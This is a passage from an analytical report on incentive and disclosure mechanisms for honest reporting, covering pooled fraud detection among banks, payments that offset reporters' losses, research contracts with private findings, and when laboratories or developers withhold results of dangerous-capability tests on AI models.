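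Leakage costs do not shrink as the group grows, because a bank's parameters reveal its own data however many others take part. A bank could avoid the leak by giving every transfer the same probability. If 0.4% of transfers are illicit and the bank always reports 0.4%, it scores 0.9960 on average, and a bank that knew the truth about every transfer would score 0.0040 more. The left side of the condition above is roughly the value of that gap, summed over time. A real bank would gain much less. If its model rates 1% of transfers at 20% and the rest at 0.2%, honest reporting adds about 0.0004, a tenth of the gap. The condition is therefore too weak to ensure that a bank gains more from honest reporting than it loses through the leak. The proof also treats V₀/(1 − γ) as the minimum total credit over time, but it is the maximum.

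The estimates that Ni and colleagues fitted to simulated data do not seem to meet even this condition. With V₀ at 0.247, γ at 0.87 and 0.42% of transfers illicit, the left side is about 0.008. The lowest compliance cost in any market is 0.068, before adding leakage. Unless the two sides are in different units, honesty would not be worthwhile in any of the seven markets.

### What the simulation measured

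Ni and colleagues used a synthetic set of 1.4 million transactions, covering ten days in seven markets, to test the effect of honest reports. They treated each market as one reporter, trained the models on the first eight days and tested them on the last two.

| Reporting | Illicit transfers missed | Legitimate transfers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Each market alone | 21.9% | 2.8% |
| Pooled, understated | 19.8% | 4.1% |
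| Pooled, honest | 10.4% | 5.7% |

Honest pooling halves the number of missed cases but doubles the false alarms, which matters because legitimate transfers are far more common than illicit ones. Among 100,000 transfers with 420 illicit ones, honest pooling catches about 48 more illicit transfers than separate detection and flags about 2,900 more legitimate ones, or about 60 extra false alarms for each extra case caught. Whether pooling is worthwhile depends on the cost of an investigation, which also makes banks reluctant to report.

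The simulation does not show that the credit scheme makes banks honest. Ni and colleagues imposed the understatement by multiplying the parameters by 0.8, and they say they did not derive it from the banks' incentives. The benefit of pooling also varies between their tables. Honest pooling raises the result from 0.432 to 0.471 on a measure of how well the scores rank illicit transfers above legitimate ones, where 1 is perfect. A market-by-market comparison in the appendix gives an overall gain of only 0.007, and the United States, Germany and China do worse with pooling than alone.

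This matters for another of their proposals, to give more credit to banks that exchange more transfers with other banks. They show that if the value of detection adds up link by link, a bank's Shapley value is half the total that sharing adds across its links. But when they removed the United States, the largest market, the ranking measure rose from 0.471 to 0.484, so a principal should measure what each reporter adds before paying by volume.

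### When compulsory sharing does harm

The "backfiring mandate" in the title refers to the claim that a duty to share information can leave everyone worse off than no sharing if banks have no incentive to share honestly. The argument assumes that banks compete for customers, who dislike delays and frozen accounts, so a bank that looks harder for laundering loses deposits to its rivals. If competition is strong enough, banks understate their suspicions so much that the shared model is worse than the models they could have built alone, and they still have to investigate and still suffer leaks.

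Ni and colleagues simulated welfare under several arrangements, as a percentage of the best possible result:

| Arrangement | Welfare | Markets taking part |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 53.7% | None |
| Compulsory sharing, no credit | 56.4% | 7 of 7 |
| Voluntary sharing, no credit | 61.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Sharing with credit, γ = 0.87 | 87.3% | 7 of 7 |
| Sharing with credit, γ = 0.5 | 69.2% | 7 of 7 |

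In the table, requiring sharing without giving credit for it achieves little, and less than letting two markets stay out. The mandate does not backfire, though, because no arrangement does worse than no sharing. The discount factor also matters a great deal. When γ is 0.5, a bank can never collect more than one period's worth of credit on a transfer, compared with almost seven when γ is 0.87.

The proof that sharing can be worse than not sharing assumes much of its conclusion. It assumes that reports become uninformative when competition is intense, and that detection with distorted reports is worse than detection alone. A small model with two banks supports both assumptions, but its banks rely on the pooled signal. A real bank could notice that the shared model was poor and go back to its own. The comparison also leaves out any loss of customers when banks work alone, although a bank that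 freezes accounts on its own initiative will annoy customers too.

Ni and colleagues prove that voluntary sharing among banks does no harm when customers don't mind monitoring, because a bank that expects to be worse off inside the group can stay out. The same reasoning should hold when customers do mind. The harm is plausible only if banks have to take part and use the shared model, and nobody can check whether they report honestly. A principal considering a mandate should therefore ask whether reporters can comply by sending something useless.

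### When a reporter's own report triggers its losses

The assumptions of Theorem 1 fit a bank among hundreds better than a laboratory among three. If a laboratory's positive result leads directly to an investigation, the laboratory's costs depend on its own report, it contributes a large share of the pooled evidence, and the truth may become known only because it reported. The welfare proof of Ni and colleagues also makes each bank's costs depend on its own reported probabilities, which contradicts their assumption about pooling.

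Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, worked out what to pay in this case. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless the forecast chance of rain is too high, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if she rents it. The mayor can keep the forecaster honest by paying

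proper score − the forecaster's own gain from the decision that the forecast leads to

The kickback and the deduction cancel, so only the score influences the forecast. If the decision causes the reporter a loss, the principal adds the loss to the payment. Boutilier proves that only payments of this form make honesty optimal whatever the reporter believes. The principal doesn't have to reveal in advance how it will decide, as long as it promises to adjust the payment for the decision it makes.

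In the running example, suppose the principal investigates whenever a laboratory reports a positive result, and this costs the laboratory $500,000. The principal pays $20 million a point for improving on the 2% forecast, plus a fixed sum for a positive report. The sum has to satisfy four conditions:

| What the laboratory has | What it might do instead | What this costs it in score | The extra payment must be |
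|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | Claim a negative one | $99,100 | At least $400,900 |
| Positive result | Say nothing | $61,500 | At least $438,500 |
| Negative result | Claim a positive one | $99,100 | At most $599,100 |
| No result | Invent a positive one | $61,500 | At most $561,500 |

So the extra payment must be within $61,500 of the true loss. Laboratories hide positive results if it is too low and invent them if it is too high. The principal could instead rely on the score alone, but would then have to pay about $101 million per point to stop a laboratory from falsely claiming a negative result.

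Covering the loss can cost more than the information is worth. A laboratory gets a positive result 21.2% of the time, so the principal would pay an average of $106,000 per laboratory, while even the most valuable of the three reports is worth only $62,200. An entry fee would shift this cost to the laboratories, but they would then refuse to take part unless they had to. The better solution is to wait for two positive results before investigating. If an investigation costs all three laboratories the same, there is then only a 32% chance that a laboratory's own report decides whether the principal investigates, and the score alone can outweigh a loss of about $310,000 instead of $99,100.

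**Losses that grow with time.** Some losses grow the longer others know the result, for example when a rival uses it to catch up. Under the time-weighted payment, a laboratory with a positive result in month 1 gives up $26,800 by waiting until month 3. If it loses $50,000 for every month that the result is public, waiting saves it $100,000. The principal would have to add at least $36,600 for each of those months to make prompt reporting worthwhile, and adding $50,000 would offset the loss exactly.

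A report can also affect whether the predicted event happens. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) shows that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation when this occurs. For example, a bank might have a 50% chance of failing, but a forecast of 95% would frighten its depositors and raise that chance to 95%. Under a quadratic scoring rule, the forecaster expects to score 0.75 by reporting 50% and 0.95 by reporting 95%. The principal should therefore score reports on facts that the reports cannot change, such as whether a past transfer was illicit, rather than on whether harm follows.

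### When the principal does not know the loss

An auditor can check what a bank spent on an investigation, but the bank's loss from a competitor learning about its customers can only be estimated. Boutilier shows that rough estimates still limit misreporting. If the principal knows each possible gain or loss to within a range of width δ and always uses the midpoint, the reporter can gain at most δ by lying. Under the quadratic score, the reported probability is then at most √(δ/K) from the truth. With K at $20 million, that limit is 5 percentage points if δ is $50,000 and 1.6 points if δ is $5,000.

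These lies are most tempting near the point where the principal would change its decision. Suppose the principal investigates when the reported probability is above 5%, and the investigation costs the reporter $50,000 more than the principal pays them. Anyone who believes the probability is between 5% and 10% will report just under 5%. Boutilier points out that mistakes here do limited harm, because a principal close to its own threshold is nearly indifferent between the two decisions.

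Raising the stakes of the score shrinks this range but never closes it, since a reporter just above the threshold can cross it at almost no cost. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, prove a general version for a principal who knows only an upper limit on the reporters' outside interests. For any payment scheme, there are beliefs for which the decision will be wrong by at least

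(total outside interests / payment budget) × sensitivity of the decision

So no finite budget can guarantee an undistorted decision, unless the decision ignores the reports. In their example, a city consults several experts, and its spending on flood barriers rises in proportion to their average forecast. Leaving aside constants and slowly growing terms, the error halves if the city doubles its budget or the number of experts, and falls to a quarter if the city makes its spending half as responsive to the average forecast. But doubling the number of experts on the same budget also halves what each can earn, so each has less reason to work hard on the forecast.

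Wüthrich and colleagues get close to this limit by concentrating payments where the decision responds most to the forecast. In the investigation example, they penalise errors most heavily around 5%. They also find that a finite budget can be enough if the outside interest is a bribe. A construction company that wants a bigger barrier will not pay the experts more than it expects to gain, so the city only has to make bribery unprofitable.

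Reducing the reporter's loss is often cheaper than paying for it. Ni and colleagues discuss Section 314(b), a US programme, alongside sharing mandates, but it is voluntary. ACAMS Today, a magazine for anti-money-laundering specialists, quotes the US Treasury's financial crime agency as saying that banks that share information get a "safe harbor" from liability and that it "strongly" encourages them to share. This protection doesn't pay for investigations or bring back lost customers, but the principal no longer has to estimate or pay for the part of the expected loss that it removes.

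## Decide whether to pay for interim findings at all

The banks in the previous section already hold the records behind their reports. When a company hires a scientist to develop a drug, she has to work to produce her information, and the company cannot see how hard she works. She may notice something promising under the microscope long before any trial succeeds. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (Li, 2026) shows that under some conditions the company gains nothing by paying her to report such a finding, even though it would like to know about it.

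Researchers do hide and invent progress. Li cites a 1997 survey in which 19.8% of life-science faculty had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in three years. *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) cites a survey of software practitioners in which 86% had come across false reports.

### A scientist who gains by keeping quiet

In Li's model, a project is either good or bad, and at first nobody knows which. Each month the scientist secretly decides whether to work. Work may produce a success, which everybody sees and which ends the contract. It may also produce a finding, which only she sees and which proves that the project is good. The company can pay her but cannot fine her. Li's illustrative example, with months and dollar amounts filled in, runs as follows:

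- The project is good with probability 75%.
- A month of work costs the scientist $100,000 in effort. A success is worth $800,000 to the company.
- A month of work succeeds 50% of the time on a good project and 10% of the time on a bad one.
- It produces a finding 10% of the time on a good project and never on a bad one.
- Nobody discounts the future.

Suppose first that the company can see findings. After a finding, the scientist has a 50% chance of success, so a $200,000 bonus for success is enough to cover her effort. Before a finding, each month without news makes her more pessimistic. Her chance of success falls from 40% in month 1 to 34% in month 2 and 27% in month 3, so the bonus needed to cover her effort rises from $250,000 to $294,000 and then $368,000.

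However, those bonuses would reward the scientist for doing nothing in month 1. She would learn nothing, so in month 2 she would still expect a 40% chance of success, and the $294,000 bonus would be worth $17,600 more to her than the effort costs. To remove this gain, the company has to offer $368,000 in each of the three months. It stops after month 3 if no finding has appeared, because a fourth month would add $18,900 to the project's expected value but $75,500 to the scientist's expected gain.

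Now suppose that only the scientist sees findings. If she gets one in month 1 and reports it, her bonus drops to $200,000 and she earns nothing beyond the cost of her effort. If she keeps quiet, she expects to gain $126,300, made up of $84,200 in month 2 and $42,100 from month 3, which she has a 50% chance of reaching.

Li calls the condition that removes this temptation the no-concealing constraint. Let Y_t be the scientist's expected gain after reporting a finding in month t, and b_t the bonus for success before any report. When the contract pays only bonuses and nobody discounts, the constraint is

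Y_t ≥ p × b_(t+1) − c + (1 − p) × Y_(t+1)

where p is the chance of success on a good project and c is the cost of a month's work. The right side is what she expects from working one more month in silence and then reporting.

### Why one posted schedule is enough

The company could pay a lump sum of $126,300 for reporting a finding in month 1, but then a scientist without a finding would claim one to collect it. Raising the bonus for success after a report is safer, because a scientist with a real finding is more likely to earn it than one without.

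1. The company makes the gain from reporting as small as the no-concealing constraint allows. A scientist who has idled is more optimistic than one who has worked, so she expects more findings per success. One who has hidden a finding already has it ready to report. Moving pay from reports to successes therefore makes both kinds of cheating less attractive, while an honest scientist expects the same total.
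2. Reporting now pays exactly as much as staying silent and working for the bonuses on offer. Everyone with a finding knows that the project is good, so they all value the remaining bonuses equally, whenever they made their discovery. The company can give each of them the right amount by posting one schedule of bonuses that ignores reports.
3. A finding is now worth something to the scientist, because it tells her that the high bonuses ahead are worth working for. This gives her an extra reason to work early, so the company can lower the early bonuses.

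The resulting schedule pays $357,000 for a success in month 1, $361,000 in month 2, $368,000 in month 3 and $200,000 in any later month. Li proves that no contract does better for the company, even one that also uses wages, severance pay and payments for reports.

How long the work goes on still depends on the scientist's information. In month 4, a scientist without a finding has a 21% chance of earning $200,000. That chance is worth $42,000, which is less than her $100,000 of effort. A scientist with a finding has a 50% chance, worth $100,000, which just covers her effort, and Li assumes she carries on.

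Bonuses rise during the first three months because an early finding is worth more than a late one. Let F_t be the scientist's expected gain from a finding in month t. Without discounting,

b_(t+1) − b_t = (chance of a finding but no success / chance of success) × (F_t − F_(t+1))

with both chances as she sees them in month t. A finding is worth $122,600 in month 1, $84,200 in month 2 and nothing in month 3. The ratio is about 0.09 in each of the first two months, so the bonus rises by $3,600 and then by $7,400 to make up for the shrinking value of a discovery. After month 3 only scientists who know that the project is good are still working, and $200,000 is enough for them.

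### What proof is worth

Suppose every finding is hard evidence, such as a laboratory record, which the scientist can withhold but not invent. Li proves that the same schedule remains optimal and that the company's profit does not change, because the posted schedule already gave the scientist no reason to invent findings.

In this example, seeing the findings directly would help the company only slightly. It would lower the scientist's expected gain from $61,760 to $61,580, so monitoring her is worth less than $200. Li shows that privacy hurts the company only if it would pay for more than two periods of research when findings are visible. In another of his examples, privacy shortens the research from six periods to five and leaves both sides worse off.

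This result assumes that the company uses a finding only to decide how long to fund the work and how much to pay. A principal who would also use the finding for something else, such as delaying the release of a dangerous AI model, needs to hear about it. Under the posted schedule, however, the scientist neither gains nor loses by reporting, so any small inconvenience could keep her quiet.

The finding also has to be conclusive or nearly conclusive. Li shows that the loss from ignoring reports shrinks towards zero as false findings become rare. False findings are far from rare in this report's running example, where the capability tests give a positive result for 20% of harmless models.

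### When the scientist can also hide a success

Rising bonuses become a problem if the scientist can choose when to reveal a success. Under the schedule above, she would gain $11,000 by waiting until month 3 to announce a success from month 1.

Li studies this case for a fixed length of research, without discounting. The scientist can prove a success whenever she likes, and makes no further discoveries while she holds it back. A posted schedule is still optimal, but it must never rise. It takes one of two forms:

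- **A flattened schedule** pays the highest research bonus in every research month and the low bonus afterwards. In the example, that is $368,000 for three months and then $200,000.
- **A constant schedule** pays the same bonus until success, at a level where a scientist without a finding is just willing to work in the last research month. In the example, that is $356,000.

The constant schedule is optimal if findings on a good project are no more frequent than successes on a bad one. Both rates are 10% in the example, and the scientist expects to gain $62,800 under the constant schedule and $67,700 under the flattened one. If findings are more frequent, the flattened schedule is better when the project looks unpromising at the start, and the constant one is better when it looks promising.

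A constant bonus removes the reason to wait without rewarding speed. A principal who values prompt reports should let the bonus fall a little each month.

### When the finding is bad news

A finding may instead prove that the project is bad. If work on a bad project is wasteful, the company wants the scientist to stop, and she has little reason to continue. Li gives a condition under which privacy then costs the company nothing:

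1 − p_H ≥ (1 − p_L) × (1 − q_L)

Here p_H and p_L are the chances of success on a good and a bad project, and q_L is the chance of a finding on a bad one. Under this condition, a month without news is encouraging or neutral, so idling no longer keeps the scientist more optimistic than working would. The company can pay a bonus that just covers her effort each month, and nothing after a report. With q_L at 50% and the other numbers as before, the bonus is $250,000 in month 1 and $245,000 in month 2. A scientist who knows the project is bad would need a $1 million bonus to keep working, so she stops, and she gains nothing by hiding or inventing bad news.

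If bad news is rarer, finding nothing is discouraging again, and paying for reports does help, provided the scientist can prove what she found. With q_L at 20%, Li's contract pays $200,000 for a success and $444,000 for proof that the project is bad. A month of work on a bad project then earns her $100,000 on average, which just covers the cost of her effort. If she didn't need proof, she would claim the $444,000 on the first day.

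The conclusion changes if even a bad project is worth working on. The company must then pay the $1 million bonus to keep work going after bad news, and an optimistic scientist could invent bad news to get it. When silence is encouraging and nobody discounts the future, Li finds that the company should offer $1 million to everyone if a success is valuable enough, and otherwise let the work stop after bad news.

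### When the reporter profits from the funding itself

In Li's model, an idle scientist gets nothing from the contract while she waits. Green and Taylor study a reporter who can divert the project's funding for personal benefit, and they reach the opposite conclusion from Li about reports.

The project needs two breakthroughs in a row. Only the reporter sees the first, and cannot prove it happened. Everyone sees the second, which completes the project. A posted schedule with a fixed final deadline fails because a reporter who still lacks the first breakthrough near the deadline gives up and diverts the funds. When a short time Δ remains, the chance of making both breakthroughs is roughly proportional to Δ², but the gain from diverting funds is proportional to Δ. If the principal threatened to cancel any project without reported progress, the reporter would claim progress it had not made.

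Green and Taylor's solution is a soft deadline. The principal asks for no reports before that date, and then asks whether the reporter has made the first breakthrough. A reporter who says yes gets a fixed final period to finish. One who says no goes on probation, during which the principal may cancel the project at random, with the same probability at every moment. A reporter who announces the breakthrough before the project is cancelled gets the same final period.

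The average time to cancellation equals the length of the final period, so a false "yes" gives the reporter no more money to divert than an honest "no". Suppose each breakthrough takes a year of work on average, the project costs $1 million a year, completing it is worth $10 million, and the reporter benefits from half of what it diverts. The soft deadline then comes after about 35 months, the final period lasts about 16 months, and the risk of cancellation on probation is about 6% a month. Green and Taylor also found that the principal gains by making reports slightly costly to submit.

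*Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns* (Feng, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposes a similar scheme for a contractor who hides idleness by inventing setbacks or postponing reports of real ones. A setback late in the project triggers a lottery that either cancels the project or gives it extra time.

Real funders' practices are only weak evidence for either model. Li notes that the US National Institutes of Health generally sets the amount for each year of a grant at the start and uses progress reports to decide whether to continue. Green and Taylor cite the agency's vague warnings about late reports as an example of something like a soft deadline.

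### When the reporter dislikes what follows

In *Screening for Breakthroughs*, Curello and Sinander (2020) consider a reporter who would lose if the principal used its discovery. A cement company, for example, may find a process that cuts emissions but raises its costs. It can prove the discovery or keep quiet, and a regulator controls how profitable the company is in the meantime.

In their simplest case, the regulator treats the company generously until a deadline and harshly afterwards, unless it has disclosed a discovery. If it discloses at time t, before the deadline T, it receives for ever a yearly profit of

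X_t = (1 − e^(−r(T − t))) × u⁰ + e^(−r(T − t)) × u*

where u⁰ is the generous level, u* is the harsh one and r is the discount rate. With levels of $10 million and $4 million a year, a discount rate of 5% and a deadline in year 10, a disclosure today secures $6.4 million a year. A disclosure in year 5 secures $5.3 million, and one after the deadline $4 million. Each amount equals the average, after discounting, of what the company would get by never disclosing, so it gains nothing by waiting. The regulator can add a small premium to make prompt disclosure strictly better.

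The generous terms come early because a company stops receiving them once it makes a discovery. Curello and Sinander prove that only schemes of this form can be optimal when, under the old technology, lowering the reporter's payoff changes the principal's payoff at a constant rate. In other cases, the terms may worsen gradually instead of on one date. Both results still hold when the reporter's hidden effort affects how soon the discovery comes. The main drawback of these schemes is that companies that truly have found nothing also get the harsh terms.

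*Designing Deadlines* (Madsen 2022) studies an expert who wants to prolong the job. The best contract combines a deadline with incentive payments that decline as the deadline approaches. Curello and Sinander note that this works only because the principal has some evidence besides the expert's reports, however noisy, of whether the project is finished. Without that evidence, no contract could separate experts whose work is finished from the rest, because they all want the job to last as long as possible.

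### When the product is a forecast

*Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (Li and Libgober, 2023) studies how to get as much work as possible from a forecaster, such as an analyst who looks for warning signs in a company's accounts. The reward is limited and depends on the analyst's reports and on what eventually happens. The analyst works in private and can make up discoveries.

They show that the reward for having found nothing should never rise over time. Otherwise the analyst could idle until it rose and then report having found nothing. They identify three situations in which the principal needs only one report, at the end: a period without a discovery gives no information about the outcome, every discovery settles the outcome, or only one kind of discovery is possible. In other situations, dated reports with changing rewards can sometimes induce more work if the job lasts long enough.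 Their principal has no use for the forecast before the final date, so the result concerns effort rather than promptness.

### A test for the designer

The designer should first ask what the principal would do differently on the day it heard about a finding. If the principal would only fund the work for longer or pay less for success, the reporter can often make that decision itself under a posted schedule. If the principal would warn somebody or stop a release, it needs the report and has to pay for it.

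| What the designer finds | What to use | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| The principal would act on a finding outside the contract, and the truth comes out later | Payment for what the report adds to the forecast | The payment exceeds what the reporter gains from silence |
| A finding matters only for how long the work continues | Posted bonuses for success | Findings are nearly conclusive, and idling brings the reporter nothing |
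| The reporter can also hide a success | Posted bonuses that never rise | The reporter can prove the success when it reveals it |
| The reporter can prove that further work is pointless, and silence is discouraging | A lump sum for the proof | Nobody can forge the proof |
| The reporter benefits from the funding itself | A soft deadline, then a progress report | The principal can commit to cancelling at random |
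| The reporter loses when the principal uses the discovery | A deadline, with better terms for earlier disclosure | The principal will worsen the terms even for those who found nothing |
| The principal needs one forecast by a fixed date | A score for the final report | One of Li and Libgober's three situations applies |

A laboratory that tests a model for a dangerous capability usually belongs in the first row, because the principal wants the result itself. If the laboratory also developed the model, it belongs in the sixth row too, and the payment has to cover what it loses by disclosing the result.

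Deadlines also affect how people behave before the deadline arrives. *Deadlines in Product Development* finds that large rewards for late success encourage people to put off work, so a firm may do better with a hard, early deadline even if it ends some projects worth continuing. In teams, *Delay and Deadlines* (Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn, 2014) shows that as a shared deadline approaches, partners who have succeeded stop saying so, to keep the others working. A principal who sets one deadline for several laboratories should therefore have each laboratory report directly to the principal, without seeing the others' progress.

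## Deal with reporters who can prove a result but may stay silent

Sometimes the principal cannot pay the reporter, and the reporter cares only about what its audience concludes. A drug company wants investors to think well of its trial, and an AI developer wants a regulator to think its model is safe. Whether a reporter with hard evidence discloses it depends on how the audience interprets silence.

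In most of the examples below, a result is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The reporter wants the audience's estimate of the result to be as high as possible.

### Why silence can give a reporter away

Suppose everyone knows that a laboratory has a result. If laboratories always stayed silent, the audience would estimate 0.5, so a laboratory with a result of 0.8 would gain by publishing. Once every laboratory above 0.5 publishes, silence means a result between 0 and 0.5, and the audience lowers its estimate to 0.25. Laboratories above 0.25 then publish too, which lowers the estimate to 0.125, and so on until only laboratories with the worst possible result stay silent. Economists call this process unravelling.

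In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved that a salesman who can show or hide each piece of data about a product, but cannot misstate any of it, ends up hiding nothing that matters. The salesman can always show everything, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer's estimate lower than the full data would justify. A rational buyer's estimates are also right on average, and since none are too low, none can be too high. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

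The proof also covers vague statements. If the salesman says a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer assumes the product only just meets it. A regulator should likewise take "the model failed most of the tasks" to mean that it failed slightly more than half.

Milgrom points out that the proof relies on the extreme assumption that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". A laboratory's test logs can prove what it found, but not that it found nothing else.

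### When silence is safe

Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, studied companies that may or may not have information. A company without information cannot prove that it has none, so a company with a bad result can stay silent and look like one that has no result.

Let p be the probability that the reporter has a result, and v the audience's estimate when it hears nothing. A reporter with a result above v publishes it, and one with a result below v stays silent. Silent reporters are therefore a mixture. A share 1 − p of all reporters have no result, and the audience's best estimate for them is 0.5. A share p × v have a result between 0 and v, which averages v/2. The audience's estimate has to match this mixture:

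v = [(1 − p) × ½ + p × v × v/2] / [(1 − p) + p × v]

Multiplying out gives pv² + 2(1 − p)v − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

v = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

| Chance that the reporter has a result | Reporters withhold results below | Withheld results per 100 reporters | Share of silent reporters hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 21 | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 22 | 68% |
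| 99% | 0.09 | 9 | 90% |

Even a 1% chance that a reporter has no result lets those who have one withhold the worst 9% of results, which are usually the ones the principal most needs to see. Reporters withhold at least as many results when 90% of them have one as when 50% do, because more of them have something to hide. But at 90% the audience is much more suspicious of silence, so reporters disclose moderately bad results that they would withhold at 50%.

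*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes the same breakdown when an audience must judge both what is true and what the speaker knows. Its example is Alberto Gonzales, a former US attorney general whose motives as a witness were still unclear years later.

In the running example, a test is either positive or negative, and a developer wants a low forecast. The developer publishes a negative result, which lowers the forecast from 2% to 0.5%, and hides a positive one, which would raise it to 7.5%. If the audience thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer has run the test, silence raises the forecast to 3.0%. At 90%, silence raises it to 5.6%, and at 99%, to 7.3%. The developer still gains by hiding a positive result, but as that chance rises, the gain becomes so small that a modest payment for reporting could outweigh it.

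### Record when tests start and finish

A principal can reduce the hiding of results by making it public that a result exists. The record that it exists should come from someone other than the reporter, such as an outside laboratory or the company that supplies the computing power, because a reporter can't prove its own statement that it ran no tests.

Proof should cover the end of a test as well as the start. Suppose everyone can see that a laboratory started a test, but only the laboratory knows whether it crashed. If one test in ten crashes, the laboratory has a result 90% of the time, and it will hide any result below 0.24 by claiming a crash. If it must prove each crash with a log, and only one test in a hundred fails without leaving a usable log, it can hide only results below 0.09.

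Even an incomplete record of who has finished a test helps. Suppose 50 of 100 laboratories have a result. With no record, 21 of them withhold it. If an outsider confirms that 40 of the 50 finished a test, those 40 publish, because everyone knows they have a result. Only 10 of the other 60 laboratories have one, so the audience is less suspicious of silence, and the lowest result a laboratory will publish rises from 0.41 to 0.48. About 5 laboratories now withhold a result. This assumes that laboratories cannot keep their worst tests off the record.

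### How silence changes over time

Reporters eventually publish some results they first withheld, simply because the audience becomes more confident over time that they have one. Suppose an unfinished test has a 50% chance of finishing each month. The lowest result a company will publish then falls from 0.41 in month 1 to 0.33 in month 2, 0.26 in month 3 and 0.20 in month 4. A company that gets a result of 0.30 in month 1 publishes it in month 3, while one that gets 0.80 publishes immediately. The principal therefore hears good results promptly, middling ones late and the worst ones last or never.

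**Bad news from outside.** A company with a result of 0.30 may publish sooner if bad news arrives from elsewhere. Suppose an accident with a similar product in month 1 convinces the audience that no product of this kind deserves more than 0.6. The audience's estimate for a silent company drops from 0.41 to 0.25, so the company publishes its 0.30 at once to raise the estimate. Kwon suggests that such a disclosure is a sign that managers had been withholding the information. One laboratory's alarming result can have the same effect on other laboratories that tested similar models, so a principal who sees several reports soon after bad news should ask when each test finished.

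Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011), in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, show that this mechanism produces clusters of negative announcements, while good market news slows disclosure. Clusters form only if companies could have disclosed before the news arrived. In the example, if companies could report only after the accident, it would lower both their results and the threshold for disclosing them, and 59% of results would exceed the threshold with or without the accident. When companies can report earlier, those with good results have already done so, and the accident leads companies to disclose the middling results they have been withholding.

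Companies that expect outside news also have a reason to wait for it. Suppose a company has a result of 0.43, while silence is worth 0.41 this month. Next month's news will raise the value of silence to 0.55 or lower it to 0.25, with equal probability. If the company publishes now, the audience's estimate is 0.43 in both months, a total of 0.86. If it waits, it gets 0.41 this month. Next month it can stay silent after good news and get 0.55, or publish after bad news and get 0.43. The total averages 0.90, so it waits. In a summary of the 2011 paper with the same title, Acharya says this motive can lead to an "information blackout" in which nobody discloses anything voluntarily before the news. A principal that has scheduled its own announcement should therefore collect results well before the date is known.

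A company may also wait because it hopes for a better result to publish instead. *Not Only What but Also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2014) found that the audience can then interpret the same result more favourably if the company discloses it later. This is surprising, because a company that reports late would seem more likely to be hiding something.

Suppose a company may learn two results. Each has a 50% chance of arriving in month 1 and, if it doesn't, a 50% chance of arriving in month 2. The audience's expectations are low at first, so in month 1 the company would publish any single result above 0.1. By the end of month 2 it has published only one result, which is excellent. This makes the audience more optimistic about the other. Before taking the company's silence into account, the audience now thinks the other result is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

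In month 2, the audience estimates the missing result at 0.33 if the company published the excellent result in month 1, and at 0.37 if it published it in month 2. A company that published in month 2 presumably did not have the excellent result a month earlier. If it already had the other result then, that result must have been below 0.1, or the company would have published it. The audience can therefore rule out that the company has been hiding a result between 0.1 and 0.33 since month 1. Those values are below the average the audience would otherwise expect, so ruling them out raises the estimate.

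The advantage applies only to the audience's opinion in month 2. In month 1, the audience had a higher opinion of the company that published, so waiting is not always the best choice. A 2012 version of the paper by Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz shows that managers disclose earlier when they care more about the current share price, for example because they are about to issue shares or expect a takeover. A principal can create similar pressure by scheduling a decision that matters to the reporter, such as a contract award, soon after the tests should finish.

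### What company announcements show

Evidence from companies partly fits these models but does not establish why managers wait. Acharya cites research showing that warnings of poor earnings cluster within industries while good news does not, and that companies issue these warnings faster when market conditions are poor. He also argues that strategic disclosure helps explain why individual shares tend to have occasional large gains while market indices tend to have occasional large losses. Companies volunteer good news one at a time, but bad public news prompts many of them to disclose at once.

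Clusters could also have another cause. Tse and Tucker (2010), in *Within-industry timing of earnings warnings*, hypothesise that managers wait to warn investors until soon after their peers do. Because industry conditions as well as a company's own problems can cause an earnings surprise, this timing would make a shortfall look less like the manager's own fault. In the model of Acharya and colleagues, managers instead respond to a fall in the value of staying silent, and the dates of warnings alone cannot show which motive they had.

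The patent process more closely matches the case of unobserved arrival times. The US patent office privately notifies a company when a patent is near approval, and the company has wide discretion over when to announce it. Guttman and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Lansford documenting that companies time these announcements strategically.

Delay also affects how information spreads within an industry. Das, King and Pandit found that the share prices of similar companies move 24% less when an early announcer reports its earnings later than expected, according to UIC Business' *Timing Matters in Earnings Announcements*. This measures a drawback of late reporting, but it does not test either theory of why companies report late.

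### When the reporter chooses what to run and show

A public record of one finished test is of little use if the laboratory ran ten. Milgrom shows that when a buyer can take in only a limited number of findings, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. If a laboratory runs ten independent tests and shows the best three, their average is typically about 0.82. An audience that thinks the laboratory ran only three tests will believe that figure. If the audience knows about all ten, it can correct for the selection by assuming that the other seven are no better than the worst of the three, which brings its overall estimate back to 0.5.

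Repeating a test causes the same problem in the running example. A model with the dangerous capability has a 20% chance of testing negative on one test. If the developer runs the test three times in private, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one negative result is 49%. If the developer then shows only one negative result, the forecast should fall from 2% to about 1.0%, rather than to the 0.5% that would be right if the test had been run once.

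The principal should therefore have each laboratory register its method, the model version, the number of runs and the definition of a positive result before it starts testing. Registration does not ensure that the test is good, because a developer that wants a reassuring result can register a weak test, run it once and publish everything truthfully.

### When the audience takes silence at face value

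Unravelling happens only if the audience draws the right conclusion from a missing result. Milgrom notes that his game has another equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman says nothing useful. He rules it out because a buyer would not ignore precise information relevant to the purchase.

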